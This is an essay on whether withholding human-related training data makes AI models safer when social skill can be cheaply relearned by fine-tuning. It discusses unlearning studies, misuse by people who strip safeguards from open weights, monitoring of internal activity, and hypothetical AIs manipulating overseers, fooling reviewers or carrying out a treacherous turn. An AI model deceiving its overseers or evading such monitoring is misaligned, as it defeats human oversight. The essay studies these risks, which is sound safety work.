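# Does withholding human-related data still make an AI safer if social competence is cheap to add?

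## What domain restriction is meant to prevent, and what relearning cost measures

Domain restriction is an idea from AI safety research for building a capable system that knows little about people. A developer trains the system only on data from a chosen field, such as mathematics, physics or biology, and leaves out the novels, news and conversation from which ordinary language models learn how people think and act. The resulting system should be bad at deceiving or manipulating anyone, even if something else about it has gone wrong. The standing objection is that a little further training may restore what the developer withheld, in which case withholding it may have achieved almost nothing.

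A model trained only on physics and engineering can find the weak point in a turbine design, even though its data contained no story in which one person fools another. Suppose someone gets a copy and spends a weekend training it further on a few thousand novels and a large archive of chat logs. The result may be an engineering model that can also talk a bank clerk into resetting a password, or one that writes bad dialogue. Whether the original was safer than an ordinary model depends on which of these happens, how many resources the extra training took, and whether the original had already learned more about people than anyone had noticed.

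A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model trains on billions or trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of data, as the person with the novels is doing. Prompting does not change the weights. The user puts instructions, examples or documents before a question, and the model uses them for that answer only, which researchers call in-context learning.

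A developer can try to keep a subject out of a model by filtering the data before pretraining or by unlearning afterwards. Filtering removes the material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In unlearning, the developer takes a model trained on all the data and trains it further until it stops showing the knowledge. Domain restriction is similar to filtering but more drastic, because it keeps only one subject and drops the general text.

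### What the proposals ask for

The case for withholding human-related data from an AI goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A human model here is whatever inside an AI lets it predict how people think, feel, judge or act. Much safety research creates human models deliberately, by training systems on human approval or behaviour to teach them what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant thought researchers should also develop approaches that avoid human models.

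One of their reasons is that human models make audits less independent. People check an AI's work with their own judgement, and a system that models this judgement can produce work that passes the check without being good. Another is that engineers may implement a sound design wrongly, and the resulting misbehaviour is likely to be worse if the system knows a lot about human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes a system pursue the opposite of what people value. They also say that outsiders could threaten the things people value to gain leverage over a system that cares about those things. A faulty system could also use a good psychological model of the people in charge to manipulate them, by working out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

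Kumar and Garrabrant's other two reasons, mind crime and unexpected agents, are more speculative. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating sentient beings that exist only inside a computation, and a detailed enough model of a person might be such a being. Unexpected agents are goal-directed parts that could arise inside a system because it has to predict goal-directed people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling made such agents only slightly more likely.

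Fine-tuning by a stranger matters more for some of these worries than for others. Mind crime and most of the bugs concern the system as its developer runs it, which a fine-tuned copy on someone else's computer does not affect. Fine-tuning matters more for manipulation, because a person may want that ability and make an effort to add it.

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that avoiding human models is hard. It is unclear how to tell a system what would be useful without drawing on what people want, and even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about whoever set it. They concluded that a designer should decide early, because human modelling should be done very well or not at all, and they compared the decision to a single configuration bit. Relearning cost is roughly what it takes for someone else to later add human modelling to a system built without it.

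Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the general advice into a specific proposal called "STEM AI". The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. During training, people use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing, to make sure that the model's computation does not involve anything outside those problems. Hubinger expected a system without complex models of human behaviour to be much less able to trick the people using it.

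He also listed three problems with the restriction. A model that reasons only about its sandbox might still build another model that reasons about things outside it. The restriction would also limit the system's uses, although protein folding or nanotechnology alone could be very valuable. Finally, STEM AI could not help with research on aligning later systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on never reasoning about people.

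Both proposals cover what a developer's own system might do, but not what could happen if someone else trained it on novels to teach it about people. They also treat a system as either having a model of humans or lacking one, while the objection to domain restriction is about how much effort it would take to add one.

### Defining the cost

Relearning cost is the smallest amount of some resource that would bring a restricted model up to a stated score in what the developer withheld. In symbols:

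R(M, s) = min { c(a) : score(a(M)) ≥ s }

Here M is the restricted model, s is the reference score, and a is any method of changing the model, such as full fine-tuning or training a small add-on called an adapter, with any data and any learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The method's cost, c(a), is the number of tokens, the amount of computation or the money it uses. Prompting is the limiting case, in which there is no training.

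Relearning cost is defined as a minimum over all methods, but no laboratory can try every method. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, fine-tuned each model at several learning rates and reported the result most favourable to the attacker. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, picked for each model the learning rate that reached the target in the fewest steps. These are sensible precautions, but they cover only a small part of what an attacker could try. Every measured relearning cost is therefore an upper bound on the true one. A low measurement proves that the capability is easy to recover, but a high measurement or a failed recovery proves only that the methods tried were inefficient or unsuccessful.

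Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) give a more formal version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model's weights and reaches a target score. The program has to contain whatever the user adds, whether a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or the weights of an adapter, so all of these can be measured on one scale. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the true minimum here either. Program length also leaves out the computing and the trial and error needed to find the program, which may be most of the effort.

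### Which score, and which resource

The amount of information needed to adapt a model depends heavily on the reference score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the pretrained model Olmo3 32B on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought it to 72.2 per cent. The program they report for 78.4 per cent was about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, at least with the methods they tried. Either figure would be an honest answer to how much information it takes to adapt this model. They found no principled way to choose a single reference score and reported the whole curve of program length against score, which seems the right way to report relearning cost as well.

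When an experiment needs a single target, a common choice is the performance of an unfiltered twin, a model of the same design trained on the complete data. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data, then measured how much fine-tuning their models needed to predict medical text as well as the twin did. The comparison is clean, but the twin's performance has no particular connection with harm. Larger twins also predict better, so the target rises with model size. For the engineering model, the twin would be an ordinary language model of the same size, and a swindler might need much less social competence than that model has.

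A fixed test score is a stable target for measuring relearning cost, provided the test measures the right thing. O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge with four options per question, on which their unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent after training. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a one-line program could reach that score without any knowledge of biology. They cut the test down to 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, and added a version that hides the options. Tests of social understanding will also need to be checked for such shortcuts.

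Human performance would be the most meaningful reference for social competence, such as a typical adult's score in working out what someone falsely believes, or a practised telephone fraudster's success rate. It would also take the most work to establish, and the level would depend on which humans were measured.

Measuring how long a model takes to match a reference accuracy exactly can mislead. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time, the usual measure for unlearned models, as the number of passes through the removed data before the model regains its original accuracy on it. The survey also reports that Chundawat and colleagues found a model may regain most of its accuracy quickly and then take very long to regain the rest. Such a model has a long relearn time, even though it recovers enough for most purposes early on. Experimenters can instead set the threshold slightly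 below the reference or measure the whole recovery. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) measure the whole recovery by summing, over all training steps, how far the model's error is above its final level. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the total depends on the training procedure and does not show when the model became good enough to use.

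Relearning cost also depends on which resource is measured. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack ran for 10,000 training steps. It used 305 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of what the model had seen in pretraining, and took some 17 hours on two graphics processors. At three dollars per processor-hour, that is roughly $100, so the same attack can seem large in steps and small in dollars. The method that uses the least can also change with the unit. Someone short of data can train on the same thousand examples many times, while someone short of computing power would prefer more examples and fewer passes. A claim that relearning is "cheap" or "expensive" means little unless it specifies a score and a unit.

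### Latent knowledge and fast new learning

Suppose a weekend of fine-tuning on novels and chat logs quickly makes a model socially competent. One explanation is that the model had latent knowledge, an understanding of people already in its weights that did not show in its ordinary answers until fine-tuning brought it out. The other is that it had no such understanding and learned fast.

If the knowledge was latent, the restriction never worked. The model might have used what it knew in dealing with its own developer, and a clever prompt might have drawn it out without any training. If the model instead learned fast, the restriction did work, because the system that the developer tested and ran was ignorant of people. That protection may not last, since it ends once somebody supplies the data.

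Ordinary tests cannot always distinguish the two, as Lee and colleagues showed with small language models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, called the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They gave the same imitation training to a fresh network with random weights. Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same pace. Its weights therefore differed greatly from the others' in what they contained, even though the models had behaved almost identically. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to be removed.

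A model may relearn something quickly because it kept latent knowledge of it or because the material is easy to learn. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on an artificial grammar whose rules form four levels, from neighbouring symbols to the structure of the whole sequence. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half the rules. The network soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but its internal representations of them lasted for orders of magnitude more training.

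When Luo and colleagues put the network back on the full grammar during that interval, it recovered the deleted rules of the upper three levels faster than a fresh network learned them, which indicates latent knowledge. After much longer fine-tuning, the representations decayed and most of this head start disappeared. At the bottom level, the fine-tuned network was slower than a fresh one throughout, because it first had to undo its own suppression of the rules. The fresh network learned those rules within very few steps despite having no prior knowledge of them. This part of the study rests on a single training run, but one counterexample is enough to show that something can be quick to learn without latent knowledge.

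So relearning speed has to be judged against a model that never had the knowledge. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, makes that comparison, and its results differ by dataset. After brief retraining on handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten digit than a model that had never seen it. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced more of the forgotten attribute than such a model, a sign that the information was still there. The pattern of recovery during retraining can also be a clue to whether knowledge remains. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, an unlearned model's error on medical text fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the error of filtered models fell gradually.

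Prompts can also test what a model already knows, if they don't contain the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the withheld biology when the prompt included the relevant passage. The models were reading the passage, so their answers don't show that they already knew the biology.

A domain-restricted model may still have latent knowledge of people, because text on other subjects can contain scraps of human-related data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from French quoted inside English documents. Similarly, engineering text includes many accident reports, and one which records that the operator believed a valve was closed when it was open gives the model a small example of false belief to learn from.

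One could test whether such lessons had any combined effect by comparing how quickly the restricted model and an otherwise identical model, trained on data with even less about people, learn from the novels. For a fair comparison, the second model's training data needs to include plenty of prose, but none about what people think. A model trained only on equations and measurements would be a poor control because it would have to learn to read first.

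## The case that cheap relearning cancels the protection

Suppose such a comparison shows that the engineering model learned almost nothing about people. Critics of domain restriction can accept this and still argue that the restriction is worth little, because the model's ignorance is so easy to end. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The restriction protects people only while the model remains ignorant of them.
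2. The model remains ignorant only while nobody with access to it, including the model itself, has both a reason and the means to change that.
3. The means are cheap.
4. The reasons are strong.
5. So the protection is either small or brief.

The first premise is plausible because domain restriction removes only knowledge and leaves any harmful tendencies the model picked up in training. If the model later learns how people think, it should be about as dangerous as an ordinary model with the same tendencies.

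The second premise gives the argument much of its force, because the model's ignorance can end in three ways and any one is enough. An outsider may fine-tune the model, the developer or a customer may add social skills to make it more useful, or the model may learn about people by itself while it works. As an illustration, if each had a one-in-three chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that the model would still be ignorant at the end of the year would be (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. Ruling out one route completely would raise that only to about 44 per cent.

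### An outsider fine-tunes the model

To add social competence, an outsider needs either the model's weights or a service that fine-tunes the model on customers' data. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot take them back. Only one person then has to do the training well, because that person can upload the result and everyone who downloads it gets the social competence without further training.

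An outsider's reason for adding social skills to the engineering model is less obvious. A swindler who wants to fool a bank clerk can use an ordinary chatbot, which already writes persuasive messages. Fine-tuning the engineering model makes sense only for someone who also needs its special knowledge, such as a saboteur who wants to find a turbine's weak point and talk an operator into exposing it.

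The saboteur might not need to train the engineering model at all. That model could analyse the turbine while an ordinary chatbot writes to the operator. The engineering model would still know nothing more about people, but the saboteur would have both abilities. This would be clumsy if each step of the plan needed both kinds of knowledge. Where it works, the saboteur can combine the two abilities easily, however hard it is to teach the engineering model about people.

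### The developer or a customer wants a more useful system

Developers and customers have easier access than outsiders, and they usually have innocent reasons for adding social competence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained why they would want it in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 post. He starts from all the ways a system could behave, very few of which are what its users want. Each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the number of possible behaviours, so ten bits reduce a million to about a thousand, and twenty reduce them to about one.

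Shah expected the most useful systems to be the ones that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. But a system with that much information understands people very well, so it has the human model that domain restriction is supposed to prevent. A system with less information avoids this problem but is less useful.

The argument is weakest where a short formal rule defines success. A computer can check a mathematical proof without any information about the person who wanted it. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he thought there would be a limit to how useful they could be.

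He also thought that building systems without human models was probably technically feasible, but he doubted that developers would limit themselves to such systems. The restriction would matter only if nobody built the most useful systems until researchers had solved the problems with human models. That would require either very strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead that it could hold off on building them.

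Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has similar doubts. He imagines two teams, one whose AI understands people, language, technology and the economy, and one whose AI understands none of them. The second team's AI is at a disadvantage simply because there are many jobs it cannot do. He mostly agrees that such an AI would be too useless to matter, though he sees some value in using it to test safety methods.

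Byrnes's example is designing a faster computer chip. The AI would need to know in detail how existing factories work and what tools are available. It would also need an English description of what counts as a working chip, and preferably a conversation with engineers about the trade-offs. He expects a fully capable system to also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits.

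Byrnes was responding to a very strict proposal by the researcher davidad, under which the training data would contain only what would be equally likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like creatures had built the AI. He thought that at best a few extremely narrow areas of chip design would pass this test.

In a 2021 post on trade-offs between safety and capability, Byrnes used the term "alignment tax" for the extra time or money needed to get a safe system to do what an unsafe one can. The tax is infinite if no amount would be enough. A domain-restricted system comes close to this case when the job consists of dealing with people. Byrnes expected that some people would choose capability over safety by default, including competitive people, optimists, and parents whose child is dying of cancer. With a restricted model, they might only need to order a fine-tuning run to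 get that capability.

Byrnes did not think this ruled out every safety measure that reduces capability. He considered such trade-offs inevitable and pointed out that people also have a selfish reason to keep their own AI under control. He thought the size of the loss was what mattered. In mathematics the loss may be fairly small, because so much of the work requires no understanding of people.

Byrnes did not expect proof software to change the world very much, but AI has since become much better at mathematics. In 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a specialised system, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 from an encyclopedia of number sequences, as Zvi reported in the AI newsletter issue *AI #170*. So a system that only does mathematics can produce new research. This doesn't make AlphaProof Nexus an example of domain restriction, because a system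 can specialise in mathematics even if its training data includes material about people.

The same issue also contains evidence for the critics. OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mythos, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could also solve the problem, sometimes by a different argument. If general models can both do research mathematics and answer customers' letters, a developer who restricts a model gives up its ability to answer letters and may not improve its mathematics.

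Hubinger saw two ways a STEM AI might still contribute to alignment without doing the research itself. The wealth and power from its scientific advances might support work on aligning more general systems, though the same advances might also make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. The AI could also work on technology such as whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure that this would help.

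### Human models that nobody put in deliberately

A model may also learn something about people even though nobody tried to teach it. Shah called such knowledge an implicit human model. It can form whenever people produced the training data, because knowing something about them helps predict what they did.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a language model to predict the next character in records of chess games. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads information from a network's internal activity, to estimate White's Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) between turns 25 and 35.

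This first test was not very informative because most of the players had similar ratings. Even a probe on a network with random weights was wrong by only 215 points on average. The researchers then switched to the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and the probe did significantly better on the trained network than on the random one. They also found that the network's estimate of the player's skill influenced which move it chose.

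So the network had learned something about people from chess moves alone. It could do this because the games were real contests, and weak and strong players move differently. In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave the example of an AI that plays Go without modelling humans. A system that learns a game only by playing against itself has no human opponents to learn about. A developer who wants to keep information about people out of the data therefore has to consider who produced it as well as what it is about. For example, a physics model trained on students' written solutions might learn what a confused student's work looks like.

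Supervision is another source of information about people. In the same conversation, Shah and Garrabrant discussed the difference between judging a system's results and judging how it reached them. Someone who corrects each step of a system's reasoning reveals much more about how people think than someone who only marks the answer right or wrong. Shah guessed that feedback on a physics system's reasoning would increase the information about people tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales system, he guessed an increase of about 1 per cent, because the task itself already involves so much information about people. A developer who supervises a restricted model's reasoning to keep it safe may therefore be giving it some of the information the restriction was meant to withhold.

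One commenter on the 2019 post thought that avoiding implicit human models was generally infeasible, because almost every practical concept reflects human choices about which details matter. Trying hard to reduce human modelling might leave a system whose remaining human models are mostly implicit and hard to understand. Another replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, and that a definition of "human-independent" is wrong if it permits only the concepts of fundamental physics.

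The reply seems right to me about the purpose of the restriction, but implicit models still matter for relearning. Estimating someone's chess rating is very different from knowing what that person falsely believes, and it would not help anyone deceive a bank clerk. However, a large collection of such estimates might help the model learn faster when it is trained on data about people.

### The model learns about people while working

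A restricted model may encounter human-related data without anyone trying to train it. Engineers send it emails and meeting notes along with their measurements, and it can learn from them in context. Byrnes's chip designer would also have to deal with suppliers and officials. A system that does more of a job is likely to see more information about the people involved.

Shah's argument in the conversation published in August 2021 concerns a system that seeks out information about humans. The usual case for STEM AI is that it could not carry out a treacherous turn, which means behaving well until it is in a position to act against people and then doing so. Success would require a model of humans, which the system lacks.

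Shah pointed out that this may not last. If the system has goals, more resources will probably help it achieve them. To get resources, it has reason to learn about the outside world, which includes people. A sufficiently intelligent system could learn about them very quickly and then carry out the treacherous turn. Shah thought it was reasonable to worry that the system would have goals, but perhaps not to take this for granted. Hubinger thought the best possible STEM AIs would probably have goals that put them at odds with humans, unless their developers managed to prevent it.

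Shah mostly accepted the case for STEM AI, however, for systems only somewhat smarter than humans, and he considered it the less risky approach at that level. He worried about what happens as systems become arbitrarily more intelligent. Garrabrant replied that he intended the restriction only as a temporary measure, and Shah had no objection to postponing the problem this way.

If Shah's concession is right, the argument that easy relearning cancels the protection depends mainly on the other two routes until AI is well beyond human ability. Those routes require only someone who wants a socially competent model, and such people already exist.

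There is little direct evidence on how quickly a very capable system could learn about people. The idea that a powerful mind needs very little data is familiar from fiction. In the story *That Alien Message*, exceptionally bright students see only the first 32 rows of a mysterious grid of binary data and try to predict the next 224. The story illustrates the idea, but it isn't evidence of how many emails a physics model would have to read before it could manipulate the person who wrote them.

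Some of the learning may not need any data about humans. An audience member at the 2021 conversation asked about a system that reasons about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals, and that might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found this scary, though less so than a system that models humans, and worried very powerful systems might have to think about agents to do anything useful. Shah thought a developer who took the restriction seriously should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. Otherwise the model would already have a general theory of how agents behave and would only need to learn the particulars about people.

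### What can be measured, and what is a judgement about incentives

The third premise, that social competence is easy to add, is an empirical claim. Experimenters can estimate how much training a model needs to relearn social competence, and test how much it learns about people from ordinary work documents. These tests are less informative about Shah's third route because they use existing models, and his worry concerns much more intelligent ones.

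The first premise can also be partly tested, by teaching a restricted model about people and measuring whether it deceives them as often as an ordinary model does. The second premise depends on who has access to the model and what those people want. A developer can largely establish who has access by checking who holds the weights and who can fine-tune them, but has to judge what those people want.

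The fourth premise is mostly a judgement about incentives. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common model in which developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so they choose the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. On this model, domain restriction looks like a poor choice for a company that sells a general assistant, and a much better one for a laboratory that only wants proofs. But the post warns that developers do not always choose safety measures this way. They might keep a restriction that is no longer worthwhile because of a law or a public promise, or drop a worthwhile one because a single customer is impatient.

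## The case that a higher cost still protects

Even if critics are right that domain restriction gives only small or brief protection, it can still prevent some misuse, or last long enough for the developer to monitor the model at work or check a design it has produced. Defenders of the restriction therefore have separate arguments about misuse, monitoring and audits, and easy relearning weakens the first much more than the other two.

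### Misuse: some people give up

A safeguard can reduce misuse without stopping everyone. To teach the engineering model about people, someone needs training text, a powerful enough computer, some skill at fine-tuning, and time. Some people who would use the result to cause harm lack one of these, and others will lose interest before they finish.

This argument has three premises. People who would misuse the model differ in resources and determination, so each added requirement stops some of them. Those who give up have no equally good substitute. And those who succeed do not share the result with those who gave up.

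The first premise is the easiest to accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools made by others, while skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all the weights, and the best-resourced groups have data and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

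They also point out that the third premise often fails, because one professional team can release an altered model for everyone else. The second premise fails whenever a saboteur can get the same result by pairing the engineering model with an ordinary chatbot.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned the general reasoning into a formula. They considered an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and whose safeguards take time to evade. The expected harm is:

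Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. A safeguard uses up some of people's time without changing how much they are willing to spend, so someone who spends a month may get only as far as they would have in three weeks without it.

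In this model the lost time grows with the number of requests, because a user may have to evade the safeguards repeatedly. An attacker who fine-tunes a restricted model loses time only once. If the fine-tuning takes time e, the chance of success after time t equals the chance after t − e with an ordinary model. A weekend's delay may stop someone who would have given up by Monday, but it makes almost no difference to a team that has a year. Once somebody uploads the fine-tuned model, e shrinks to the time it takes to download it.

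Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Their hypothetical developer runs the assistant on its own servers, so it can ban accounts and correct a dangerous weakness within a month of finding it, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

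The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contrasts this approach with an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing at all. A developer of the engineering model would probably start with an inability argument, since the model knows too little about people to manipulate them. If an outsider can fine-tune the model, the developer has to argue instead that few people will bother to do so.

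Public health offers some evidence that small obstacles can have large effects. In 1998 the UK limited how much paracetamol a pack could contain, although people could still buy more than one pack. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* lists a 43 per cent fall in suicides by paracetamol in England and Wales, with no matching rise in suicides by other methods. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of such reviews, reports less consistent results. Hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11 to 31 per cent in five of six studies. One review found mixed evidence on deaths, but later studies linked the limits to fewer deaths.

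So an obstacle can stop people who could have got round it. But a delay can outlast a suicidal crisis, which is often short, whereas a saboteur may plan for months. One person can also get round the restriction on a published model on behalf of everyone else, which isn't possible with a limit on the size of medicine packs.

Counting each requirement separately can also exaggerate the protection, because the same people tend to meet several of them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They expected good training data to be the main obstacle. The biology test and datasets they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might need expertise that is even harder to get. Novels and chat logs are much easier to find, so the friction argument may be weaker for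 social competence than for biology.

### Monitoring: any thought about people is a warning

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. By his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what "close" meant. He thought a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but his main worry was that someone watching its internal activity could not tell which it was doing.

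Imagine overseers who can see roughly what a system is thinking about, but not why. A system that is thinking about a bank clerk's beliefs may be working out how to explain a form to the clerk or how to fool the clerk, and the two would look much the same. A system that is thinking about turbine blades would look different from both. Garrabrant's argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs like this:

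1. A system has to think about people in order to manipulate them.
2. With perhaps twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people.
3. They have no hope of distinguishing honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking in such a system.
4. A system that works only on physics has no legitimate need to think about people.
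5. So its overseers should forbid all thinking about people and treat any sign of it as a warning.

The rule would be useless for an ordinary assistant, which has to think about people constantly to do its job. For the engineering model, the rule only requires checking what the model is thinking about, which is easier than judging its motives.

Garrabrant described the check in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Overseers would look for information about people inside the system. He compared this to a method for preventing racial bias in credit scoring, in which engineers test whether the network's last layer reveals an applicant's race, then train the network until it no longer does. A check for human models would have to be much better than that. He did not think standard mutual information was the right measure, and suspected nobody had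 yet invented the right one.

Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. He disagreed mainly about the plan as a whole, because he thought having people supervise how a system reasons was over a hundred times more likely to work than avoiding human models.

Garrabrant acknowledged that his approach has a safety risk of its own. A system that cannot learn to reason from people has to discover reasoning by a long search, something like evolution, and may end up thinking in ways nobody understands. This is a problem for his second premise, because overseers may not recognise a thought about people if the system's thinking is alien to them. Garrabrant was unsure which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to study both.

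False alarms are another difficulty. The chess network described earlier learned to estimate players' skill from their moves, and an engineering model might similarly learn something about people from accident reports. If the alarm sounds at every trace of this, the overseers will soon ignore it. They would need to know how much the model normally represents people and look for an increase, which is more complicated than forbidding such representations altogether.

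Easy relearning does not refute Garrabrant's argument, because the argument is about the developer's own system. A developer who adds social competence will know that the rule no longer applies, and an outsider who fine-tunes a copy would not have let the developer monitor it anyway. The difficulty of relearning matters most when the model learns about people while working. The more emails it has to read before it can manipulate anyone, the more chances its overseers have to notice, provided their tests can detect the change.

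### Audits: a design by a system that cannot aim to please

The audit argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The developers think they have made the AI safe but are not completely sure. They test it on data from an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and measurements to support it. The developers must then decide whether to use it for the real city.

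Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to adopt an AI's design for a city should depend partly on whether the AI models humans. If it does, its design may suit the reviewers better than it suits the city. An AI without a human model cannot aim for the reviewers' approval, so their approval is better evidence that the design is good.

The difference could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of an AI's designs are bad, and reviewers approve nine in ten of the good ones and one in ten of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the AI learns what impresses reviewers, and they start approving eight in ten of its bad designs despite being as careful as before, the chance falls to about 53 per cent.

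Kumar and Garrabrant compare human models to the past tests a student might use to prepare for an exam. The exam score is a fairly good measure of what the student knows if the student studied the material. If the student studied past tests instead, the score measures skill at passing tests, and the higher it gets, the less it may indicate about the student's knowledge of the material.

The argument assumes that the reviewers have no independent way to check the design, that a bad design can look good to them, and that the AI does not know what looks good to them. The first assumption is false for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, so the argument adds little there. The argument matters more for something like a transit system, which has no such check.

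Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a transit system is hard to design without knowing anything about people, because people will use it. Giving the AI only the information about people that the task requires might partly solve this. For example, hourly passenger counts reveal a lot about where people travel but very little about what persuades a reviewer.

Even an AI that knows nothing about its reviewers can end up fooling them. When the reviewers find a flaw, the engineers will probably debug the AI and try again. After many rounds, the engineers may have selected a version whose flaws the reviewers happen to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it less worrying than an AI that uses a human model while it searches for a design, because that search applies this selection pressure more often.

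The benefit for audits depends on what the AI knows when it produces the design, not on how easily someone could teach it more. If someone trains the AI on novels the following weekend, neither the approved transit design nor the evidence that it is good changes. The critics are right that this protection ends when the AI learns about people, but by then it may already have protected the audit.

Latent knowledge would be a much more serious problem, because the AI could have used it while designing. The same is true of anything the AI learned in context, for instance from reviewers' comments on earlier drafts. An auditor therefore needs to test what the AI knew at the time and check that the version tested is the one that made the design.

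### One layer among several

O'Brien and colleagues take a position between the critics and defenders of filtering. They treat it as one of several safeguards, so that one may work where another fails. Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but the holes rarely line up.

Their experiments show why a single safeguard is not enough. Filtering alone does not stop a model from using the withheld biology when it appears in the prompt. Circuit-breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the filtered models much worse at this. But circuit-breaking alone soon wore off under fine-tuning, even on harmless text, while the filtered models remained ignorant of the withheld biology after the same harmless fine-tuning. The combination resisted a wider range of attacks than either safeguard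 alone. Even so, none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

A developer can also add another safeguard during pretraining. Filtering always leaves some documents that teach the unwanted subject, and a stricter filter removes more useful material along with them. The method in *DETER* (2026) therefore periodically interrupts pretraining to suppress what the model has learned about that subject from the remaining documents.

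How much protection filtering adds depends on who holds the model's weights. A developer that keeps them can screen prompts and answers and decide who may fine-tune the model, so filtering serves as a backup in case someone gets past these controls. Filtering can also make access more flexible. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive information only when serving trusted users.

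When anyone can download the weights, the developer loses those controls and has to rely much more on what it did during training. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available for such models, though not a complete one. They also recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could fine-tune it to do. By that standard, an engineering model that someone could easily teach about people should count as one that already understands them. The restriction is therefore most needed when the weights are open, which is also when easy relearning weakens it most.

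A developer can also release a model in stages, rather than keeping the weights secret or publishing them at once. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies already use basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who had mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the results. They also suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. Social competence fits neither description very well, because it is a skill and people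 reveal something about how they think in most of what they write.

### When a safeguard makes people careless

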